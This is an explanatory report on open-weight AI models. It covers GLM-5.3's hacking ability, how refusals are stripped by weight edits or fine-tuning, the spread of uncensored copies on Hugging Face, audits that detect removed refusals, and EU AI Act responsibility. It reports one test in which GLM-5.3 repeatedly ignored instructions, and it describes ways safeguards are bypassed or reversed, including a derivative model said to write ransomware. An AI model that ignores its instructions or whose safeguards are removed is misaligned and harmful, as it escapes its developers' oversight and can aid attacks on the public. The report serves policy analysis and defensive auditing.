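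Open-weight models have also been catching up with hosted ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a gap of six to seven months, while CAISI estimates about four. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed again over the summer, but a comparison made at release still goes out of date within months.

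Comparing gpt-oss with o3 has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues used versions of o3 that rarely or never refused, to set a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. But OpenAI can close the account of someone who misuses o3, so gpt-oss and o3 can carry different risks even if their scores are equal. The comparison with other open-weight models is therefore fairer.

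### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model during that time. A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published an outside assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

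They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it was good at building exploits. The table also includes CAISI's results. Most of the figures come from a summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 12% (50 of 410 attempts) | Mythos Preview: 14% (56 of 410) |
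| Anthropic: taking control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

Anthropic and CAISI got very different results on ExploitBench partly because Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt, while CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts at each task. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic's figures make it look almost equal to Mythos Preview, which was five months old by then. The gap was six attempts in 410, which could easily be chance. CAISI's comparison shows GLM-5.3 well behind the best US models of the time. Both testers ran the US models with their safeguards off.

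An attacker working on a private copy can discard failed attempts, so even a 12% success rate can be useful. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

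Anthropic separately measured willingness to comply with harmful requests. GLM-5.3 as released refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, but simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated runs. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100% figure is from a copy of GLM-5.3 whose refusals Anthropic had removed by editing the weights. That copy did as well as the original on science questions.

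The edited copy complied in all 50 runs of one simulated scenario, but it still refused other clearly harmful requests between 2% and 12% of the time. Even in that scenario, 50 runs can't rule out occasional refusals. If the copy refused 6% of the time, it would still have about a 4.5% chance (0.94^50) of complying in all 50 runs.

Vonk points out that Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its warning also suits its business. But others have confirmed the model's ability. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

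There was less evidence of actual harm. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence, but the weights had been out for little more than a month, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues also note that defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws.

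GLM-5.3 also raises a doubt about the gpt-oss study. OpenAI had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. A year later, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, changing only the later training, and more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit benchmarks. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls this ability emergent and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. In either case, further training can sometimes add a great deal of capability. A developer's test before release shows what its own team can get out of the weights at the time, but the weights will still be available when others have better training methods.

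### What remains when the refusals are gone

Testing a copy of a model that doesn't refuse helps show whether the original lacks an ability or is only refusing to use it. On OpenAI's test of long answers about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it always refused, so its score gave almost no information about its knowledge. The copy that had extra biology training and didn't refuse scored higher than the expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing.

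The modified copy, however, still scored below the expert score of 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for this skill. An attacker who removed the refusals would still have had a model that was poor at the task. Developers of open-weight models would like to create more such gaps in ability on purpose, or make refusals much harder to remove.

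### Training weights to resist modification

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made safeguards harder to remove by repeatedly simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the original weights so that the safeguard would survive it. Unlike ordinary safety training, this method also rewards the model for behaving well after someone has tried to change it. In their tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

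The training covers only the attacks its designers thought to simulate, so a model can withstand every attack its developer tries and still be vulnerable to others. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such defences, and that tests could easily make them look more durable than they were.

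Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model, can also be reversed. Compressing the model to 4 bits can largely undo it. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can too, even though some versions are meant to prevent this. This suggests that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it, since 100 examples could hardly teach a whole subject from scratch. Bengio and colleagues describe the technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

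The release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 gives no reason to revise that judgment. Modified versions were online within days, despite Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work. Vonk argues that Z.ai may well have added real safeguards that were removable. Those safeguards could still help a company that runs the published version unchanged.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can instead try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the data from which a model first learns. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and a classifier then decided which of these to remove. Most documents never needed the slower classifier check, so the filtering took little compute compared with the training itself.

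O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the missing material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the best existing defences added after training. Removing such a model's refusals does not supply the missing knowledge, so an attacker would also have to find the right text and pay for much more training.

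OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging, though it doesn't contradict this result. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other sets of biology data. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving a dataset probably leaves most facts in it, because important facts appear in many documents. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a filter that removes nearly every document on a subject.

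Wallace and colleagues also suggest that attackers might not quickly improve gpt-oss by adding more biology data, since reducing that data made so little difference. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that restoring the hazardous documents they had filtered out might make the model more dangerous.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. This matters more now that models routinely browse the web. Web access was one of the two main sources of improvement in the modified gpt-oss, so testing a filtered model without web search could seriously underestimate the risk. Filtering may still have some value, because a model without background knowledge might understand less of what it finds.

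Model size is another uncertainty. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary science it has learned. Measuring this properly would require training a large model twice, once with the material and once without it, which few developers could afford.

Filtering training data is poorly suited to removing hacking knowledge because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding skills are commercially valuable and also useful for cyberattacks, so a developer that filtered them out would lose much of what its customers pay for. Developers can't always rely on refusals either, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits even with its safeguards intact. Stricter filtering of GLM-5.2's original training data might not have prevented the jump in GLM-5.3's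 hacking ability, because that jump came from later training, in which Z.ai largely gave the model more practice at writing code and finding flaws.

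## Hugging Face and the hosting of modified models

Within days of GLM-5.3's release, people could download a version that someone else had edited to remove refusals. Many such copies are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face did not make most of these models, but its rules help determine how easily people can find the modified ones.

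### Counting modified models

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed trained refusals through a refusal-direction edit, fine-tuning or a related method.

The researchers searched the site for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face keeps a model's files. GPT-5 then sorted these and rejected about 30% as false matches, leaving 12,360: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets that 10a Labs calls malicious.

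Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so their precision and recall are unknown. Precision is the share of the 12,360 repositories that belong in the count. If it were 90%, the total would fall to about 11,100. Recall is the share of all modified models on the site that the search found. It is harder to guess because a keyword search will miss a model that has had its refusals removed but has an ordinary name.

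NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with refusal-direction edits, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July.

| Source | When | What it counted | Number |
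|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Published January 2024 to March 2026 | Original modified models, any method | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Published January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| NPR | Listed in May 2026 | Models with refusal-direction edits | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Listed in July 2026 | Models with any of three tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

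NPR's figure almost certainly includes compressed copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals up to early March, and at the recent rate of about 338 a month there would have been roughly 4,400 by the end of May, even counting every method of removal. NPR's total is still far below the 12,360 that 10a Labs found, probably because it covers one method and relies on uploaders' labels. The 10a Labs total also includes at least 936 copies that have since disappeared from the site. The increase from 6,000 in May to 6,500 in July may come from the extra tags rather than growth. Two 2025 studies that 10a Labs cites used different methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 modified models.

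None of these numbers measures how many people use the models, and even the largest is about 0.4% of what Hugging Face hosts. The growth in modified models is clearer than their total number. From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month. In November 2025, somebody released a tool that automates most of the work, and people published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing such models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

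### Why copies outlast a takedown

Many home computers lack the memory to run a modified model as first published, so other people compress it and publish the smaller version. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 accounts that repackage modified models this way, and only 24% of the accounts that produce modified models also repackage them.

On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about 1.9.

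Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest made 2,905. It takes requests from the public and automates part of the work. Another made 936, choosing models whose descriptions advertised that their safeguards had been removed. An account affiliated with the busiest one made 364, out of more than 26,000 models it has converted.

Repackaging is a normal part of sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads, found that groups that compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models had become a new layer of intermediaries between those developers and the public. Accounts that copy modified models mostly handle them the same way other accounts handle ordinary models.

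A compressed copy contains all the weights it needs, so it keeps working if Hugging Face deletes the original. The copies stay in other accounts, under other names and in other formats. Some are also on Ollama, which offers a program for running models on a private computer and its own library of models to download. A takedown by Hugging Face doesn't affect that library or the files people have already saved and can upload again.

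In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. Users had made pornography with these models without the consent of the people depicted. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, then uploaded them in bulk to Hugging Face.

In a November 2026 case, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that carried malware. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five, but that a copy of one remained available on Ollama. The uploader had advertised two of the models as uncensored, so people who look for models without safeguards may be putting their computers at risk.

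Hugging Face could automatically block any file whose hash matches that of a file it has removed. This would stop exact copies, but a compressed version has a different hash, and most of the repositories that 10a Labs found contain compressed versions.

10a Labs argues that changes at a few large repackaging accounts would affect availability more than action against the many producers. That is probably true in the short run, but somebody else could take over the work, because the conversion is partly automatic and the originals would still be there. The account that made 936 copies is already gone from Hugging Face (10a Labs does not say who removed it), and 10a Labs says the account's models are still circulating. Closing the account with 26,000 conversions would mostly remove ordinary models.

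### Hugging Face's rules and the October removal

Hugging Face can remove a model, disable access to it, or suspend or close the uploader's account. Its content policy bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces these clauses. Another clause, apparently written for Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified outside dispute body.

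The policy also lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories. The company introduced an earlier version in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), where it made consent a core value and promised to intervene in disputes between users and model makers only when necessary. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company argues that openness lets many people examine a model for possible harms, but acknowledges that it also means less control over risk. Before disabling access to a model that the community flags as high-risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the owner to make it private, or have the owner approve each person who wants to download it.

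It is unclear whether a model without refusals breaks Hugging Face's rules. The ban on content "designed" for attacks depends on purpose, and someone may remove refusals in order to write crime fiction or test a security product. The ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code is broader, but many ordinary coding models would also write malicious code if someone bypassed their refusals.

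In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same creator still had another edited GLM-5.3 on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other creators still offered models for offensive security. One creator described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for that purpose, and its makers claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers.

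Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. If it removed that model for its advertised purpose, the model whose makers say it wrote ransomware seems at least as clear a violation. The company may have received a complaint about the model it removed and none about the others. Uploaders can't tell from these decisions what the rule is, and the easiest way to comply may be to change a model's description and leave its weights as they are.

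On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require customers to use Nvidia's chips. He also suggested that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation (Xinhua, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD*, 2026), but gave no new rule for modified models. Hugging Face's policy, dated 10 April 2025, has apparently stayed the same. ConductAtlas had recorded no change by its capture of 21 October 2026, about seven weeks after the announcement.

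GitHub faces a similar problem with tools that remove refusals and applications that use modified models. Its rules are more specific than Hugging Face's about some harms and more permissive about hacking. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy bans projects that promote or suggest using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it.

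GitHub's *Active malware or exploits* policy explicitly allows security content that could serve either research or attacks. GitHub assumes that people post it with good intentions and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. GitHub might therefore accept a model advertised for offensive security that Hugging Face's wording appears to ban. In practice, both sites host plenty of such material. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended modified models, and its classifier labeled 411 of them explicitly malicious.

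### Arguments for hosting and for removal

Those who want Hugging Face to keep these models argue that removing a model's refusals does not make it a weapon. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the edit "turns a model into an answering machine", and told NPR that AI is a tool much like a search engine. Security researchers use modified models, and police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The applications on GitHub partly support this view. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and 10a Labs classified three-quarters of all the applications as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

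The same developer also argues that a few large companies decide what their models will discuss, and expects existing power structures to become permanent if only powerful people can get unrestricted models. Removing models from Hugging Face would not cause this by itself, since anyone could still edit a copy at home. The argument is stronger against a rule that also banned the editing tools.

The usual objection to removing modified models is that criminals can strip out the safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that mass distribution differs from a determined criminal doing the work alone. Edited models may also harm their users. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some cheerfully encourage a user who proposes building a bomb, which could push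 an isolated person further.

The disagreement is about how much a small obstacle matters, and 10a Labs has some relevant evidence. The number of new applications using modified models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, around the time Ollama made models easier to install and before the automated tool caused the surge in new models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. If convenience drives the use of modified models, making them harder to find should reduce it.

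This evidence is suggestive at best. People were probably building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, so the timing alone can't isolate Ollama's effect. Convenience also probably matters most to casual users, who include most people with harmless reasons and impulsive people with bad intentions, while a skilled criminal group would lose little without it.

Andy Arditi, who led the 2024 research on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about hosting modified models. A host could leave these models available but keep them out of its recommendations, require an account and a stated purpose for the most capable ones, and remove those that their makers promote for attacks. These measures would inconvenience researchers only slightly, but the host would need to know which models had lost their refusals, including those whose makers don't say so.

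### Auditing a checkpoint against its original

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Hugging Face* that the platform already scans uploads for malicious code. These scans look for harmful programs hidden in files, so they won't detect missing refusals in an edited model, where only the weights have changed.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes an audit that compares a checkpoint with the original model. It combines measurements of how the checkpoint responds internally to harmful requests and how its weights have changed.

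For the internal measurement, Hurtado used 500 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on a similar topic that began with the same verb. The audit runs the requests through the original model and averages the activations for each kind in the middle third of the network. The difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction and a gap, which is the distance between harmful and harmless requests along that direction. The audit then measures the candidate's gap along the same direction and divides it by the original's. A ratio near 1 means the candidate still responds to harmful requests much as the original does, and the ratio falls towards 0 as refusal disappears.

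The second measurement starts by subtracting one set of weights from the other. A standard method from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, breaks the difference into separate components, each with a strength. The audit asks what share of the total squared strength belongs to the strongest component:

- concentration = s₁² ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …), where s₁ is the largest strength

If a weight change has three components with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 1 and 1, so the strongest component accounts for 9/11 of the squared change, or about 82%. With four components of equal strength, each would account for 1/4. Deleting a single direction from the weights puts nearly all of the change into one component. Ordinary fine-tuning usually adjusts many things at once, which spreads the change across more components.

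The audit combines the measurements by converting each to a number of standard deviations from a comparison group's average, signed so that higher numbers are more suspicious, and adding the results. In an invented example, the group's gap ratio averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its concentration averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A candidate with a gap ratio of 0.15 and a concentration of 0.9 scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. One with a gap ratio of 0.9 and a concentration of 0.5 scores −1 − 1 = −2, which suggests a harmless change.

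Each measurement makes up for a weakness in the other. The gap can look fairly normal in some edited models, including some that reason in writing before they answer, but the change in their weights still stands out. Concentration can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. When Hurtado retrained an edited model to refuse, the model refused every harmful test request, but its concentration was still 1, the maximum.

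Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public checkpoints without refusals and 37 benign ones from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's output. The benign group had 28 fine-tuned models and nine blends. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, had confirmed that the 57 gave unsafe replies to harmful requests.

| Measurement | AUROC | Edited models caught in unseen families | Benign models flagged in unseen families |
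|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ratio alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Concentration alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen edited model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. The 57 edited and 37 benign models form 2,109 pairs, and the edited model had the more suspicious combined score in about 2,000 of them. AUROC doesn't depend on where the auditor sets the pass/fail threshold. At the threshold that worked best on this set, the audit caught 53 of the 57 edited models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 benign ones.

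The last two columns of the table show results from a harder test. Hurtado set the cutoff using all but one of the model families and then applied it to the family left out, as a host would have to do with a new model. The false alarm rate of 11% represents four of 37 models, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

That rate is too high for automatic removal. 10a Labs' count implies that roughly four in every 1,000 models on Hugging Face have lost their refusals. At that share, an audit of 1,000 models would catch three or four of them and wrongly flag about 110 others. The share must be higher among chat models, since many models on the site never had refusals to lose, but most flags could still be false. Hurtado recommends that a person review each flagged model. The reviewer could send it harmful and harmless test requests.

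The test set probably made the audit look better than it would in use. Hurtado left out 14 checkpoints that still refused, so the results don't cover partial or failed edits. The benign group had no models with strengthened refusals, which the concentration measurement tends to flag, and no compressed models, which make up two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs found. The rounding in compression adds small errors throughout the weights, which would probably lower the concentration and make an edit harder to detect. The gap ratio might not make up for this, since Kadadekar found compressed copies that had largely stopped refusing even though their refusal direction was almost unchanged.

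Resources are a smaller obstacle. Hurtado had assembled 273 checkpoints but could fully process only 71 on one workstation, because each required downloading and running the whole model. Hugging Face already stores the files and could audit far more, perhaps starting with popular models described as keeping their original safeguards.

### Attested references and signatures

A determined owner can train an edited checkpoint to pass the audit. But the audit's most basic weakness is that both measurements depend on which original model is used for comparison. If the uploader chooses an original that has already lost its refusals, the gap ratio will be close to 1, the weights will hardly differ, and the uploaded model will pass the audit.

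Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does less damage than using a compromised one. Hurtado compared an edited Qwen3 chat model with the version from before its chat training, which was clean but wasn't the model that had been edited. The concentration fell from 1 to 0.77, still high enough to detect the edit. The comparison fails when the reference is compromised, so the host has to get an attested reference from a source that the uploader doesn't control.

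A developer can attest a checkpoint by signing its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed that hash, and can check whether their own file has the same hash. The host also needs to know that the public key belongs to the developer, for example because the developer publishes it on its website.

An account's name is weaker evidence of a model's origin than a signature. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes fake accounts that posed as Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. One model falsely attributed to the genetics company 23andMe had thousands of downloads before anyone noticed. Hugging Face has verified the profiles of large companies since 2022, but this only helps people who download directly from those profiles. A signature can also help people who get the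 file from another site, because it can travel with the file.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, its repositories also track the history of their files. An auditor can therefore record which version of a model served as the reference, in case the developer later uploads new weights under the same name.

A valid signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model refuses harmful requests. Compression alone can also make a file fail to match the signed original, so a mismatch doesn't prove that somebody removed the refusals. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing and signing compressed versions themselves. A host could also repeat the compression from the signed original and compare the results, if the method gives the same output every time.

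### Tracing which checkpoint came first

An auditor also has to know which original model to use. Uploaders often name it, but 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3% of the repositories it examined. Tests that compare weights or replies can usually show whether two models are related. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran one such test on their own collection. It found 91% of the related pairs, and over 99% of the pairs it reported were correct. But most of these tests give the same result whichever model comes first, so they can't show which model was derived from the other.

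To tell which of two related models is the parent, Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose weights are positions on a map, and fine-tuning moves one copy of a parent model a mile east and another copy, the witness, a mile north. From the parent, the two copies lie in directions at right angles, which have a cosine similarity of 0. From the eastern copy, the parent lies to the west and the witness to the north-west, so the directions are only 45 degrees apart and have a similarity of about 0.71. The test therefore picks as the parent the model from which the other model and the witness lie in less similar directions.

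The test identified the correct parent in 95.3% of decisions when it used a single witness. The collection had 176 language models in 16 families, and a version of the test that compares every model in a family found the original in all 16. Li and colleagues checked the results against the family relationships that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong.

The method relies on different copies changing in different ways, which may not be true of models whose refusals have been removed. If the changes to two copies are the same size and have a cosine similarity of r, the similarity is r when measured from the parent and √((1 − r) ÷ 2) when measured from either copy, so the test gives the right answer only if r is below 0.5. If two people delete nearly the same refusal direction from one model, r might be 0.9. The similarity measured from either copy would then be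 0.22, and the test would wrongly identify one of the edited copies as the parent. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing an ordinary fine-tuned model as the witness.

Finding a model's parent may still not be enough to reveal that refusals were removed. If one person removes a model's refusals and another fine-tunes the result for customer service, a correct lineage test will identify the edited model as the parent of the customer-service model. An audit against that parent would find no missing refusals, because the parent had none. The auditor has to trace the lineage back to a checkpoint that the original developer has signed.

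## Who answers for a modified model under EU and US rules

Even when the original checkpoint is known, legal responsibility for an edited model could fall on the company that trained the original, the person who changed it, the site that hosts it or the business that builds a product on it. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and its rules for them bind only the "provider". The European Commission describes the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and first supplies it commercially in the EU under their own name or trademark. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's site is still its provider, so a site such as Hugging Face does not take on these duties by hosting it.

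### One third of the original compute

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

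Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation by a chip. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens. Using the common estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier would have to use more than a third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Change to the example model | Training compute, in FLOP | Share of the threshold |
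|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction edit | None | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00006% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.6% |
| Further training on 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120% |

(Finding the refusal direction takes some computing, but only enough to run the model on a set of requests.)

In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals, so a fine-tune far smaller than the one in the second row can weaken a model's safeguards. A fine-tune on ten examples would use less than a millionth of the compute test's threshold.

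If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. This lowers the example model's threshold about thirtyfold, but the short fine-tune is still more than 50,000 times too small to reach it.

The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test at first. This spares many businesses that fine-tune a model for customer service a lot of paperwork. But the test is based on how much effort a modification takes, and removing a model's refusals takes so little that it would probably not meet the test.

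The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the one-third test, and a Commission FAQ that was online in April 2026 repeats the test.

### Significant changes that take little compute

The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so a modification that uses less compute could still count as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, because it tells businesses that modifiers become providers only exceptionally, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

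Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that compute can't be the only test of whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, because small interventions can greatly change a model's behaviour. They would add a short review of the likely consequences, and either test could be enough. Changing the weights responsible for refusal would typically make the modifier a provider.

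| Change | Under the compute test | Under Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| Editing out refusals | Modifier is not the provider | Modifier typically becomes the provider |
| Short fine-tune on ordinary business data | Modifier is not the provider | Usually the same, unless the review finds a major new risk |
| New system prompt | No training compute to count | Usually no new provider, unless the prompt demands something like hate speech |
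| Different temperature | No training compute to count | Usually no new provider |

Training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so the review in the second row would have to test the model with harmful requests as well as examine the training data.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, also warn that the threshold may miss changes that alter a model's risks but take little compute. They are compliance professionals and suggest that cautious businesses document every modification, whether or not the law requires it.

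There is a good argument, however, that the original developer stays responsible when someone removes a model's refusals. Edited Llama models score almost the same on exams, which shows that removing refusals barely affects generality or capabilities, so only systemic risk could make the change significant. The European Commission gave large-scale modifiers their own safety duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. But any developer who publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the refusals, so that reason for shifting responsibility doesn't apply. This seems the more natural reading of the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

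The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. OpenAI keeps the weights of its customers' fine-tuned versions, so it might count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training examples. The Commission also treats later development by the original provider as part of the same model. A company that retrains its own chatbot therefore remains the provider, and the retrained version usually doesn't count as a new model.

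Someone who edits an ordinary model may take on few new duties by becoming a provider. The duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document it, have a copyright policy for any new training data and publish a summary of that data. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes the documentation duty, and a refusal-direction edit involves no new training data to summarise. None of these duties requires the modifier to restore the refusals. A hobbyist may have none of these duties, because the Act's definition of supplying a model requires a commercial activity, though not necessarily payment.

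### What developers of the largest models have to foresee

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the model has an open-source licence. Someone who modified such a model heavily enough to become its new provider would have the same duties.

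The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists sources of risk to assess, including the model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed and the developer's release strategy. Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model. They can also stage access, for instance by withholding the weights at first.

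No trained refusal reliably survives fine-tuning, so this promise is hard for a developer of open weights to keep. The most convincing way to keep it is probably to show that a copy of the model without refusals would add little danger, as OpenAI tried to do before it published gpt-oss.

Smaller models can fall below the Act's systemic-risk threshold. The example model, which used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below it. Unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk anyway, the Act's model rules would not require its developer or the person who removed its refusals to test whether it could help criminals.

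### Products built on a modified model

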